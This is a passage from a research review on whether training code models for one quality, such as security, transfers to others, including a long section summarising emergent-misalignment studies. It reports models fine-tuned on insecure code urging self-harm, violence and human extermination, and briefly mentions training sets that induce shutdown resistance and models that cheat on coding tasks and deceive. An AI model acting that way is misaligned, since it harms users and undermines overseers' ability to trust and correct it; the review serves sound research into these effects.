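Kadam mentions a 2025 preprint in which Sabra and colleagues from SonarSource found no direct correlation between how often a model passed its tests and how many issues SonarQube reported in its code. The two studies measured different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict the correlation of −0.96 above.

Sabra and colleagues counted issues only in solutions that passed their tests, while Kadam counted warnings in all solutions. This difference could explain both results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every model's working programs have 20 warnings per thousand lines and its failed programs have 32. If all the programs are the same length, a model with a pass rate of 25% averages 29 warnings per thousand lines, and one with a pass rate of 75% averages 23. The model with the higher pass rate has fewer warnings overall, even though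 its working programs are no cleaner than the other model's.

The bias can also go the other way. Kadam notes that a failed program may be very short and so have few warnings, which would make a weak model look better than it is.

Another difference is that Sabra and colleagues counted issues, while Kadam divided the count by the length of the code. If a stronger model writes longer programs, its code can have more issues per program but no more per line.

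Ideally, studies of transfer would report warnings both across all programs and among working programs alone. Warnings could fall across all programs just because fewer programs failed. If they also fell among working programs, that explanation would be less likely, although the working programs might come from a different mix of tasks than before.

### When the measurements create the pattern

The Gemma results in the table show how comparing unequal numbers of attempts can make it look as if transfer occurred. Training made no clear difference to the 31B model's judge rating or BaxBench score. But if a researcher gave the trained model four attempts and the untrained model one, the trained model's rating would be 0.77 points higher and its BaxBench score 5.2 percentage points higher. Best-of-four sampling alone raises the rating by 0.74 points, leaving 0.03 for training, and the BaxBench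 score by 7.1 percentage points.

Kadam trained the models using warnings from the analyzers Pylint and Bandit, then measured the results with SonarQube, which included reports from the same tools. A fall in SonarQube's counts therefore shows that the training reduced what the tools look for, but not that people would find the code easier to change or harder to attack.

Of Kadam's 66 techniques, 29 were aimed at security. Of these, 23 drew fewer warnings from a rule-based detector than best-of-*n* sampling did, but only 6 produced a larger share of programs that were both working and secure on CWEval. Results also depend on the analyzer. In one study that Kadam cites, Bandit flagged 28% to 46% of a set of generated programs as insecure, while CodeQL flagged only 9% to 17% of the same set.

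A language model that judges code can be biased. Kadam cites Moon and colleagues, who found that every judge they tested changed its scores after superficial edits, such as renamed variables or added comments. If security training leads a model to explain each safety check in a comment, a judge might rate the code as more readable even if programmers do not. On another benchmark, judges' readability scores had a correlation of only 0.02 with human ratings of Python code. After a correction for length, Kadam's judge agreed with people much better, but those people were Kadam and colleagues from the same company.

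Length may also explain part of the opening case. The secure fragment is longer than the insecure one, which is common because many security fixes add a check or a call. A model trained to prefer the secure version might learn to prefer longer answers. It could then add docstrings and tests because they make an answer longer, without having learned to prefer documentation or to associate it with secure code.

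In a precedent from ordinary language, Singhal and colleagues, whom Kadam cites, found that rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement from reinforcement learning based on human preferences. Kadam found no study that checked for this problem when measuring the readability of generated code. Training on pairs of equal length would help rule out length as the explanation, but the extra docstrings would also need to appear in answers that weren't longer throughout.

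### Which results did each explanation predict?

The clearest result in the Gemma experiment is that warnings fell substantially without a matching improvement on independent measures. We would expect this if training mostly taught the models to avoid analyzer warnings. The result also limits how strong a source type could be. Reinforcement learning reduced the share of programs with a security warning by 8 to 9 points. In the invented two-source example, documentation rises by 1.4 points for every point that a change of source raises security. If most of the change in warnings had come through a source type this strong, other good qualities should have improved by 11 to 13 points, enough for Kadam to detect on BaxBench or CWEval.

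A weaker link would be easy to miss. If it were as strong as the link between static analyzers and continuous integration in the Java projects Khatami and Zaidman studied, a change of 8 or 9 points in one marker would change the other by only about 1 point. The results are therefore evidence against strong transfer between qualities in this experiment, but not against the modest transfer we would expect from most measured associations in public code.

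The concern explanation predicts that a model will improve on whatever the program needs, including qualities that the training did not reward. The efficiency results showed no sign of this, and the results for complexity and resistance to attack showed little. But training the model to avoid warnings may have failed to produce concern. The concern explanation covers why transfer happens when it does, and there was little transfer in this experiment.

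The comparison of thirteen models gives better evidence against the idea that stronger models are generally more disposed to write good code. If they were, their programs should also be faster by default, at least on tasks where speed matters. But scores on EvalPerf, which uses demanding inputs so that inefficient programs perform poorly, hardly rose with capability. The models' success at making repositories faster on request suggests that lack of skill isn't the whole reason. An ordinary task description might not make clear that the program will receive demanding inputs, so this is weak evidence about how a model would behave if the need for speed were clear.

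The co-occurrence explanation is consistent with the same result if fast code is not especially common in carefully maintained projects, but it doesn't predict the result unless that association has been measured. Developers may also have trained their models for correctness, security and style but paid less attention to speed. In that case, the qualities would have improved together because each was a training target, and the pattern across models would not be transfer.

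## What do other cases of narrow training with broad effects show?

In the Gemma experiment, training that sharply reduced analyzer warnings changed little else, but training a model to write insecure code can change far more. It can cause emergent misalignment, in which harmful behaviour spreads from a narrow flawed task to unrelated subjects. This is the best-studied case of training on one code property having broad effects. Research on emergent misalignment covers almost nothing about documentation or speed, but it has examined the causes of transfer more closely than any study of code quality has.

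### Insecure code and its two controls

Betley and colleagues described the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published a journal version in 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed vulnerability. On eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original gave none. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) note in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity.

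Betley and colleagues ran two controls. In one, they trained the model on secure code, and no misalignment followed, so practice at writing code was not the cause. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) later repeated this comparison on GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and got the same result. In the other control, the user in the training examples asked for vulnerable code and gave a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. The answers contained much the same code as in the main experiment, but the model did not become broadly misaligned.

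The teaching control suggests that the effect depends on what the code implies about whoever wrote it. Someone who gives vulnerable code to a teacher who asked for it is being helpful, but someone who gives the same code without warning to a person who wanted a working program is being careless or malicious.

A model trained on insecure code could pick up malice even though most insecure code in public repositories presumably comes from carelessness. A calculation with invented numbers shows how. Suppose careless programmers leave a vulnerability in half of their answers and saboteurs in nine out of ten. Each vulnerable answer then makes sabotage 1.8 times more likely relative to carelessness. Even if careless programmers are 15 times more common to begin with, ten vulnerable answers in a row make sabotage about 24 times more likely than carelessness. When the prompt requests vulnerable code,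 such answers are almost no evidence of sabotage, as Marks and colleagues argue.

On these numbers, mixing secure answers into the data should weaken the effect quickly, because each one makes sabotage five times less likely relative to carelessness. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues varied the mixture, misalignment from code was still mild with 75% insecure answers. But with health advice, 25% bad answers was enough to cause misalignment, so there is no fixed threshold.

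The misalignment rates are less certain than the contrast between conditions. Domingues and colleagues note that most studies reuse the original method, in which a language model scores answers to a small set of questions, and that the result depends on the questions, the judge and the cut-off. They tested eight models and thirteen training sets on 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, such as deception and flattery. Models with nearly the same overall rate often behaved badly in different ways. For twelve of the training sets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no misalignment.

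### Does secure code do any good?

The secure-code control can't show whether training on secure code reduces misalignment, because the original GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers. Wang and colleagues came closer to testing this by fine-tuning a GPT-4o on secure code after insecure code had misaligned it. About 120 examples reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, reducing the score to 0.5% after the same number of steps.

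So secure code improved behaviour well outside programming, although good health advice did much the same. But by the end of the retraining, the model that had seen secure code wrote less insecure code than the one that had seen health advice. If a single change in the implied author had caused both the malicious answers and the vulnerable code, the health advice should have repaired both about equally. Some of the insecurity was probably a habit that the model had learned directly.

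*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts doubt on such quick recoveries. In its experiments, too, a few good examples seemed to erase the misalignment almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the lengths were matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Length could also explain the docstrings in the opening case.

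### A persona inside the model

Wang and colleagues searched GPT-4o's activations for the cause of the spread. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many directions, called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained it on activations from a sample of GPT-4o's pretraining text because they expected the relevant concepts to form during pretraining.

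They then compared the model before and after fine-tuning on bad answers. From 2.1 million latents, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most and strengthened each one to see whether that caused misalignment. Ten had especially strong effects. The most powerful responded mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text, and they called it the "toxic persona" latent. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Several of the others responded to sarcasm or deliberately bad advice.

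Their explanation is much like those Joshi and colleagues gave for truthfulness and Marks and colleagues gave for assistants: fine-tuning strengthens a persona learned in pretraining, and the persona's other habits come with it. Wang and colleagues also produced misalignment in o3-mini, a reasoning model, through reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded bad answers. A reward carries far less information than a written example, which suggests that the training drew on something already in the model.

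However, this method could not have found a latent for poor craftsmanship, because Wang and colleagues kept only latents that produced malicious, illegal or unethical answers. A latent that made the model skip docstrings would have been excluded. Their models' behaviour also doesn't look like general sloppiness. Those trained on insecure code were more likely to express a desire for control or to violate privacy, but notably less likely to give incorrect answers than those trained on bad advice.

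### Why the model doesn't learn just the narrow habit

A model could in principle learn to write insecure code and change nothing else. To study why this doesn't happen, Soligo and colleagues (2026) trained both narrowly and broadly misaligned models in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. An earlier post on the work, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, reports that they had to add a KL penalty for changes in other domains to get a model to give bad medical advice while behaving normally elsewhere. He and Vechev used a similar penalty in SVEN.

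The general solution fitted the training data better than the narrow one and held up better when the model was disturbed. It also had more influence on the model's predictions for text similar to the pretraining data. This suggests that training favours a broad change when pretraining has already made that change easy to express.

It is unclear whether a model learns "write like a well-maintained repository" more easily than "write safe queries". Pretraining text contains many villains, who by literary convention do many kinds of bad things, but the associations between good qualities in public code are mostly weak.

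### Predicting the spread before training

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data. For each of 822 test prompts, they measured how far the model's activations before fine-tuning were from their average on the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and scored its answers for harmfulness. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness.

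That figure is on the high side because it comes from the best layer in each model and correlates averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise in individual answers. Li and colleagues also found that distance did not predict the effect of adding random tokens to the end of a prompt, although this changed the answers a good deal. But the pattern held across many layers, and it was almost absent in the models before fine-tuning.

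The format of the training data also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content as close as they could. The code versions produced about half as much misalignment as the advice versions.

These findings complicate the two-source model, in which fine-tuning raises the probability of well-maintained code by the same amount everywhere. If security training spreads the way misalignment does, documentation should change most in tasks that resemble the training fragments. A short Python function for averaging temperatures is fairly similar to them, but a build script or a database design is less so, and its documentation might not change at all.

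Li and colleagues also dispute that all misaligned models share one internal direction. In the open model Olmo 3.1, removing the direction associated with bad medical advice cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3% in the model trained on that advice. Removing the direction taken from an insecure-code model instead raised them to 15.3%. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found the toxic persona latent active in every misaligned version of GPT-4o they examined. The two studies used different models and methods, so both results may be right, but it would be unwise to assume that a model has one direction for code quality.

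Their case against personas is weaker. They instructed models to act evil and found that harmfulness had no consistent relation to distance from the training data. But such an instruction applies to every prompt, so there was little reason to expect distance to matter. Fine-tuning could instead make a malicious persona more likely in contexts that resemble the training data. The evidence counts against a complete change of character, but not against this more limited change.

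### Forgetting and earlier habits

Fine-tuning may also undo some of a model's safety training and bring back behavior from pretraining. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) checked whether misaligned models resembled their pretrained versions. The two versions' harmlessness scores on each question had a correlation of about 0.3, which accounts for only about 9% of the variation. The activations for a question before fine-tuning predicted more of the variation, between 20% and 50%.

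They didn't isolate the effect of forgetting, but one of their results suggests it may contribute. They fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from a public question-and-answer site, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each question. Both sets produced broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers produced more. The upvoted answers were presumably mostly sound, so bad content can't be the whole cause. Wang and colleagues likewise saw mild misalignment and some incoherence after a few steps of training on harmless text written by people.

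Security fixes from real repositories are also text written by people. Training on them could weaken habits a model learned when it was trained as an assistant, such as explaining its code, whether or not the fixes are secure. This would tend to pull qualities the training doesn't target back towards their average in public code. That effect could explain why documentation gets worse after security training, but not why it improves.

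Domingues and colleagues note that supporters of each account have used different data, models and training methods, so nobody has properly tested the accounts against one another. The accounts may describe different parts of one process. The toxic persona latent relates to what changes inside the model, and Soligo and colleagues' results relate to why training readily produces that change. None of the studies shows that the associations came from particular pretraining data. Showing this would require altering or tracing that data, as *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* begins to do with synthetic text.

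### From hostile comments to flawed code

If training on insecure code can make a model hostile, training on hostile text might make its code worse. *SoK* tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, a general model, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a code model. The training data were 2,000 toxic and 2,000 benign examples of similar length, taken from a large collection of public comments and containing no code. The trained models then wrote solutions to short Python problems, which were checked with Bandit and Pylint.

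*SoK* reports that vulnerabilities rose by 16% after training on benign comments and 34% after training on toxic ones, relative to the untrained models. But its "vulnerability" rate is the sum of the Bandit and Pylint rates, and only Bandit is a security tool. The table lists the two rates separately for the six pairs of runs with matching settings. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

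| Model and training | Bandit %, benign | Bandit %, toxic | Pylint %, benign | Pylint %, toxic | p-value, combined rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 epoch | 1.20 | 0.95 | 13.71 | 17.49 | 0.016 |
| Llama, 8 epochs | 2.68 | 2.74 | 12.84 | 17.58 | 0.008 |
| Qwen, 1 epoch | 5.11 | 4.66 | 6.12 | 7.74 | 0.151 |
| Qwen, 1 epoch, faster learning | 4.65 | 6.14 | 13.17 | 13.19 | 0.222 |
| Qwen, 2 epochs | 3.93 | 4.26 | 7.91 | 9.14 | 0.095 |
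| Qwen, 8 epochs | 3.43 | 3.80 | 6.59 | 8.64 | 0.032 |

Pylint results account for about nine tenths of the average gap between toxic and benign training. The toxic comments therefore seem to have produced more faulty or untidy code, with little clear change in security. This is perhaps more interesting for the question of transfer between code qualities, because general sloppiness is what we would expect from a careless type of source. The result doesn't cover documentation, since the researchers counted only Pylint's errors and warnings, and missing docstrings fall in another category.

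Lost coding ability could explain the difference in Pylint reports after one epoch of training, but not after eight. After one epoch, the Llama model trained on toxic comments solved 41.6% of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 43.8% after benign comments and 48.5% before training. After eight epochs, the toxic version solved more problems than the benign one (53.4% against 46.1%) but still drew more Pylint reports.

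The Qwen results deserve less weight. The untrained Qwen model solved only 15.9% of these easy problems, which is so low for a specialised code model of its size that the test may have mishandled its output. Only three of the six pairs differ significantly when tested individually, and two of those are from Llama. The p-values come from testing each trained model five times rather than training it five times, so they don't show that another training run would give the same result.

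### From economics to politics

The cases so far begin with vulnerable code, harmful advice or abuse. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, instead used material that a content filter would pass. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with dry, factually defensible answers, which leaned right for one version of the model and left for the other. Each version moved in the direction of its training answers on topics such as criminal justice and the environment. Answers to questions chosen to have no political content, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, hardly changed.

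The right-leaning model gave extreme answers 28% of the time when asked neutrally what it thought of various social groups, while the original model never did. A model trained on 100 answers about music, written in the voice of a conservative country music fan, gave extreme answers 51% of the time.

The implied author mattered here too. When Graham and colleagues rewrote the economics answers in a chatbot's usual tone, keeping the content, the political shift became smaller. Training on answers in the voice of a snobbish lover of classical music gave less consistent results, including a move to the left on the environment. They suggest that this character doesn't correspond closely to right-wing politics. The transfer seems to have followed the habits that go with a kind of person, even where those habits didn't form a coherent ideology.

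They also put five of the training examples in the original model's prompt instead of fine-tuning it. Its answers shifted in the same direction, but less. The model must already have linked these views, and fine-tuning strengthened the link. A researcher could run the same comparison on code by showing a few secure fragments to a model that hasn't been fine-tuned and checking whether it adds more docstrings.

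### How much carries over to code quality?

Together, these studies strongly suggest that narrow training can change more than the trained behaviour. They also support part of the co-occurrence explanation, that transfer can follow associations a model has already learned. They give less support to the concern explanation, because a political shift after training on music doesn't serve the needs of anyone who asks about the environment. Still, a model might spread ideology by association but improve code by working out what the program needs.

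Generalizing from these cases to code quality is a large step, because most of the evidence concerns flaws. Improvements are hard to detect in models that already behave well, and the best example of one, recovery through secure code, may partly reflect answer length. Most of the associations also concern intent or identity. A tidy programmer who writes safe queries may be a much less vivid and consistent type in ordinary text than a villain or a political partisan. Wang and colleagues studied models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks, which is closer to bad workmanship, and found more deception but no misalignment on their main test.

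Researchers would close much of this gap if they trained models on the insecure, secure and teaching versions of the code data, gave them ordinary programming tasks, and scored the results for documentation, tests and efficiency as well as security. They would need to match the length of the training answers across the versions and report scores separately for programs that work.

If insecure code leads a model to imitate a careless programmer, its documentation and tests should get worse along with its security. But if the model imitates a saboteur, they could stay the same, since a saboteur has good reason to make the code look respectable. The teaching version should have less effect in either case. The secure version most resembles the opening case, and if the model wrote more docstrings and tests after that training, it would show that good qualities can transfer as bad ones do. Li and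 colleagues have released their fine-tuned models, including some trained on insecure code, so part of this work would require only new evaluations.

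## Which behavioural tests could tell correlation from concern?

Researchers could train models on insecure, secure and teaching code, then score how well those models document and test their code. This would show whether these qualities transfer, but not why. To separate correlation from concern, researchers would also need to measure qualities that rarely appear with secure code in public repositories, and to write down their predictions before training.

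No published study appears to have run such a test. *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (2025), which combines a literature review with practitioner workshops and an experiment, notes that most research examines each quality separately. Several other studies include useful parts of a design for one.

### The central test, step by step

The researcher begins with the pretraining code, or with a public sample as close to it as possible. A program records whether each function is secure and whether it has each of the other quality markers. The corpus association of documentation is the share of secure functions that have a docstring minus the share of insecure functions that have one. An association of 0.4 means a gap of 40 percentage points. The proportionality rule uses these differences, not correlation coefficients. The sampled functions should be similar in length, language and purpose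 to the ones the model will write in the test.

The next test is to train a model on one quality, using pairs of programs that differ only in that quality. *CoQuIR* (2025) used two language models to write pairs of programs that did the same job, one with a particular security weakness and one without, and kept only the pairs on which both models agreed. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) covers six qualities. Its researchers built training sets for speed, low complexity, brevity and few Pylint warnings from a pool of 120,833 correct solutions to programming problems. They made a security set by adding flaws to correct solutions, and also built a set for correctness. They trained six small models on each preference separately, but scored each trained version only on the quality it was trained for. Scoring each version on the other five qualities as well would give 30 measurements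 of transfer for each of the six models.

The training must also substantially improve the quality it targets. In that study, fine-tuning on the secure versions alone raised the share of secure programs by 13 to 17 points, while preference optimisation on the pairs raised it by only 0.6 to 3.5 points. Using pairs avoids teaching the model to omit docstrings, but the model may need more training before any transfer is large enough to detect.

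A control copy of the model gets the same amount of training on equally good code that is neutral on the target. For security, this could be equally well-documented functions from the same projects that handle no untrusted input. The control matters because a fine-tuning set also carries incidental properties of how people collected it, and a model can learn one of those as a shortcut (*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, 2026). If the main training uses pairs, the control should too, with the preferred version differing in something harmless, such as the order of two independent statements. In both sets, the preferred version should be longer than the other by the same amount, so that any docstrings that come from a learned preference for long answers appear in both models' output and cancel out when the models are compared.

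Both models then write programs for ordinary tasks that don't mention quality. *CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes an insecure, a neutral and a secure version of each of its cryptography tasks, and a transfer test needs the neutral one.

The tools that score the programs must be independent of the ones that selected the training data. Kadam tested a loop that sends analyzer warnings back to the model for correction. On all four models tested, the loop removed more than 60% of maintainability warnings, but a judge model rated the resulting code lower than code from best-of-four sampling. Each quality also needs at least two measures, because even accepted measures of the same quality can disagree. *On the Effectiveness of Training Data Optimization for LLM-based Code Generation* (2025) found that cleaning and selecting the training data gave code with fairly high maintainability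 scores but a poor result on code smells.

Finally, the comparison has to hold correctness and length fixed, which the researcher can do by comparing answers of similar length on tasks that both models solved. Length should be measured without comments and docstrings, because otherwise the adjustment would remove the transfer that the test is meant to detect.

### A regression with invented results

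For each untargeted dimension, the transfer is the trained model's score minus the control's, in percentage points. The analysis then fits a straight line:

transfer in dimension j = a + b × corpus association of j + error.

The slope b is the increase in transfer per unit of association. The intercept a is the transfer expected in a dimension that has no association with the target. The co-occurrence explanation predicts that b is positive and a is about zero. The table shows two invented outcomes of security training.

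| Untargeted dimension | Corpus association | Gain, outcome 1 | Gain, outcome 2 | Line fitted to outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 0.4 | 12 | 14 | 13.8 |
| Test coverage | 0.3 | 9 | 12 | 12.3 |
| Accessibility | 0.0 | 0 | 8 | 7.9 |
| Speed | −0.2 | −6 | 5 | 5.0 |

In outcome 1, a is 0, b is 30 and the line fits exactly, so every dimension changes in proportion to its association, and the code becomes slower. The co-occurrence explanation predicts this pattern, but a model concerned with what its programs need would have no reason to slow them down.

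In outcome 2, the best-fitting slope is about 14.6. The average association is 0.125 and the average gain is 9.75, so the intercept a is 9.75 − 14.6 × 0.125, or about 7.9. Accessibility improves by 8 points with no association to secure code, and speed improves despite a negative association. Correlation between markers can explain the slope, but not the gain of about 8 points in every dimension.

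That remainder does not prove concern. The regression assigns the same a to every dimension, whereas a concerned model would make a program faster only where speed matters. A uniform gain looks more like a general rise in capability, or like several instruments that all give higher scores for the same surface feature. To test for concern, the researcher would have to vary how much each program needs the quality and check whether the gains vary with that need.

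Errors in the measured associations can also create a remainder, because they flatten the line. If half of the variation in those measurements were noise, outcome 1 would typically show a slope of about 15 and an intercept of about 1.9, even though the true intercept is zero. That effect is too small to explain an intercept of 7.9, but a remainder of one or two points would mean little.

Four dimensions are also too few. Gains unrelated to the associations would still match their order exactly in 1 of 24 experiments on average. The invented gains also lie unusually close to the line. On the security benchmark CWEval, Kadam's margins of error ranged from about 5 to 9 points, depending on the model. With a margin of 7.5 points on each gain, the 95% interval for a in outcome 2 would run from about −1.4 to 17.2, which includes zero. Sixteen dimensions spread over the same range of associations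 would narrow the interval to about 2.3 points either side of the estimate.

Research on fine-tuning in general has the same shortage. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) point out that only dozens of unexpected side effects were known, too few to test theories of generalisation. They automated the search and produced 6,575 small training sets that each cause one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. None of the behaviours they describe is a code quality, but a similar search could supply many more cases for the regression.

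Their work also suggests a baseline for judging predictions from corpus associations. When shown 64 of the training sets, machine learning researchers identified the side effect in 63% of trials and a frontier language model did so in 86%, where guessing would give 50%. If a model that only reads the security pairs can predict the changes in documentation and speed as well as the corpus counts can, the counts add little. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) makes such predictions from a model's internal representations of the training data. Accurate predictions from that method would fit either explanation, since the representations could reflect co-occurrence in code or something else.

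### The nearest published experiment

The closest existing test of transfer between code qualities uses reward models, which score code instead of writing it. Reinforcement learning can use these scores as its training signal. In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter reward model on pairs of programs that differed in a single criterion. They then measured how often each version preferred the better program under each of the five criteria. Guessing would score 50%.

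| Training pairs | Correctness | Speed | Memory use | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 90.3 | 58.8 | 70.1 | 62.3 | 75.6 |
| Speed only | 74.9 | 82.7 | 66.5 | 60.2 | 69.3 |
| Memory use only | 70.0 | 67.8 | 83.7 | 56.3 | 68.7 |
| Readability only | 76.6 | 60.2 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 67.7 |
| Security only | 78.7 | 60.1 | 73.1 | 58.8 | 87.3 |
| All five | 91.8 | 83.7 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 93.3 |
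| Existing general-purpose model, same size | 87.3 | 64.6 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 75.0 |

Every version did better than chance on every criterion, which Paul and colleagues call strong generalisation. But the comparison doesn't include the same model before it saw any code preferences, so it can't show how much of this accuracy came from the single-criterion training. Much of it may not have, because Skywork-Reward-V2, the existing reward model in the last row, beat the single-criterion versions in 17 of the 20 cases where they judged a criterion outside their training. For example, the version trained on security was right about readability 58.8% of the time, compared with 75.1% for Skywork-Reward-V2.

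Paul and colleagues report that training on correctness transfers better to the other criteria than the reverse. They suggest this is because people often improve other qualities in the same change that alters what the code does. The accuracies only partly support the claim about transfer. Among the versions trained on a criterion other than the one being tested, the correctness version was the most accurate on readability and security but the least accurate on speed.

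Code qualities may also co-occur in the training pairs themselves. Many of the pairs came from GitHub commits, where one commit may both fix a flaw and tidy the code. A model could learn to prefer tidy code directly from such pairs, without any association from pretraining. Paul and colleagues did not measure how often the qualities changed together, so their results cannot be used in the regression.

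### Candidate dimensions

A good test needs dimensions whose associations with the target differ widely. The six below are only candidates until somebody measures those associations.

Runtime and energy use are the most obvious things to measure. Instruction counts are steadier than timings, and the two can give different results. In Kadam's experiments, six prompting and revision techniques scored higher than best-of-*n* sampling in 22 of 24 comparisons on a timing benchmark, but in only 5 of 24 on one that counts instructions. For a battery-powered device, memory use and calls to outside services also matter, and *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) lists both as separate measures of efficiency. Energy use depends on the hardware, and a review that Kadam cites found the evidence on the energy use of generated code limited and inconsistent. Input checks also take time to run, so the tasks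 should include programs that need none.

Accessibility is whether people with disabilities can use a program. In *Human or LLM?* (2025), Suh, Tafreshipour and colleagues had two models rebuild parts of ten real websites from written summaries, without mentioning accessibility in the prompts, and ran two automatic checkers on the results. The models' pages often had fewer problems than the originals, especially with colour contrast and text descriptions of images, but did worse on ARIA attributes, which tell a screen reader what each part of a page does. This setup suits a transfer test, although a summary of an accessible page may itself mention labels and descriptions. Automatic checkers also miss problems of meaning, as *AccessGuru* (2025) notes, so they could pass a photograph described only as "image". *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026) found few shared benchmarks,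 so a researcher would probably have to add human checks.

In constant-time cryptography, no branch or memory access may depend on secret data. A function that compares a password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch breaks this rule, because its running time reveals how many characters were right. *Constant-time decoding of Gabidulin codes and their generalizations with application to RQC* (2026) checks for violations by marking secrets as uninitialised memory and running the program under Valgrind, a debugging tool that then warns whenever a branch or memory address depends on them. Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bad*, instead ran compiled programs with different keys and compared the recorded steps. They found that compilers had put secret-dependent operations back into respected cryptographic libraries, including code with a formal proof that its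 source was free of them. The researcher should therefore score the compiled program and check the source separately, because the compiler may have introduced a violation that was not in the model's code.

Constant-time code is a useful test because it may conflict with readability. *Protecting Cryptographic Libraries against Side-Channel and Code-Reuse Attacks* (2024) describes it as error-prone to write by hand and difficult to understand. But it is a kind of security, so it counts as untargeted only when the training targets a quality other than security, such as documentation. Models may also lack the skill to write it. In *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026), only 23.3% of 240 programs by three older models compiled. A general analyser found no real flaws in the programs that compiled, while a specialised one found flaws in 57% of them.

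Internationalisation means that a program can handle different languages, scripts, date formats and currencies. A tester can feed it names such as "José" and "O'Brien", or replace all its displayed text with longer accented text and see what breaks. Many small functions never display text, and modern languages handle most scripts by default, so testers need to choose tasks carefully. Security training could also lower the score directly, because a check that accepts only the letters A to Z blocks many attacks but also rejects names like "José".

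Dependency count, the number of outside packages a program installs directly or through other packages, is easy to measure. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* treats a heavy dependency burden as a maintainability problem. But fewer dependencies are not always better. Using an established cryptography package is usually wiser than rewriting the algorithm, so a security fix may add a package. The researcher therefore has to decide before the test which packages are justified for each task. Only working programs should count, since an empty file has no dependencies.

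To score the privacy of logs, the records a program keeps while it runs, a researcher can give the program a fake password or patient number and search the logs for that value, including encoded copies. The task must require logging, because a program that keeps no logs can't leak data through them. If well-maintained projects log more, a shift toward that type of source could increase leaks, so the score should also count leaks per log entry. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Logging*, collected 101 real logging problems from 63 projects and sorted them into ten patterns, which could supply tasks. Most of the models they tested detected fewer than 20% of the failures to mask sensitive data, so a model could leak data because it didn't recognise the problem. Log privacy also overlaps with security, so it suits a test that targets a quality other than security.

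### Reversal tests

A reversal test uses a task where a usual marker of good code makes the program worse. In the simplest case, the researcher asks a security-trained model for a one-line script that the user will run once and delete, then checks whether the model adds a long docstring more often than the control does.

The size of the increase is a poor guide here, because public throwaway scripts rarely have docstrings, and a model that relies entirely on correlation would learn this too. Suppose, in the two-source example, that the request for a script lowers the probability of a well-maintained source from 30% to 5%. Security training as strong as before would raise that probability to about 12%, and the documentation rate would rise from 23.5% to 28.6%. This gain of about 5 points is much smaller than the 16 points expected in ordinary functions, but concern predicts no gain, or a fall.

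Heavy validation does measurable harm in a hot loop, a part of a program that repeats very often. A function that brightens every pixel in high-definition video at 60 frames a second would run a check inside its loop about 124 million times a second. If the program has already checked the video file, those repeated checks protect nothing. A concerned model would leave them out, or check once before the loop starts. Because validation is the target of the training, this version tests whether the trained habit adapts to the program, and only the docstring version tests transfer.

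A third reversal uses constant-time code. After training a model toward readability, the researcher asks it for a function that compares two secret tokens. Returning as soon as the tokens differ is clear and idiomatic, but it leaks information through timing. A concerned model would write the less readable constant-time version, provided it can.

A model could still pass a reversal test through correlation alone, because public code may contain enough fast loops without checks for the model to have learned that exception too. Stating the need as an unusual fact about the task reduces this risk, and the best comparison is between two prompts that differ only in that fact. Using a library that nobody has used before can remove the specific association.

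### Invented libraries

Suppose a researcher invents a library that sends readings from battery-powered sensors. One version of its documentation mentions that a batch sorted by time needs a single radio transmission, while any other batch needs one per reading. In the other version, the batch must be sorted by sensor number to need only one transmission. The program works whatever the order, and the prompt asks only for the readings to arrive.

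No public code uses the library, so neither order can be associated with validated input there. Swapping the documentation also reveals ordinary habits. A model that sorts by time in 80% of programs, regardless of the documentation, will save power 80% of the time with one version and 20% with the other, an average of 50%. Only a model that uses the documentation can do much better than that. If security training raises the average well above the control's, an association between markers in the pretraining code cannot be the direct cause.

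The documentation should state the consequence without adding an instruction such as "Always sort by time", because the test would then measure obedience to the documentation. The benefit should also not come from following a familiar rule, such as closing a file after use, which a model could apply from memory.

Models may fail this test because they lack the skill to pass it. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) found that models often call unfamiliar libraries incorrectly even when given the exact specifications. According to *Learning from Execution* (2026), a model also needs to know the limits on each function and how the functions work together. The invented library should therefore be very small, and the researcher should first confirm that both models can save power when the prompt asks them to.

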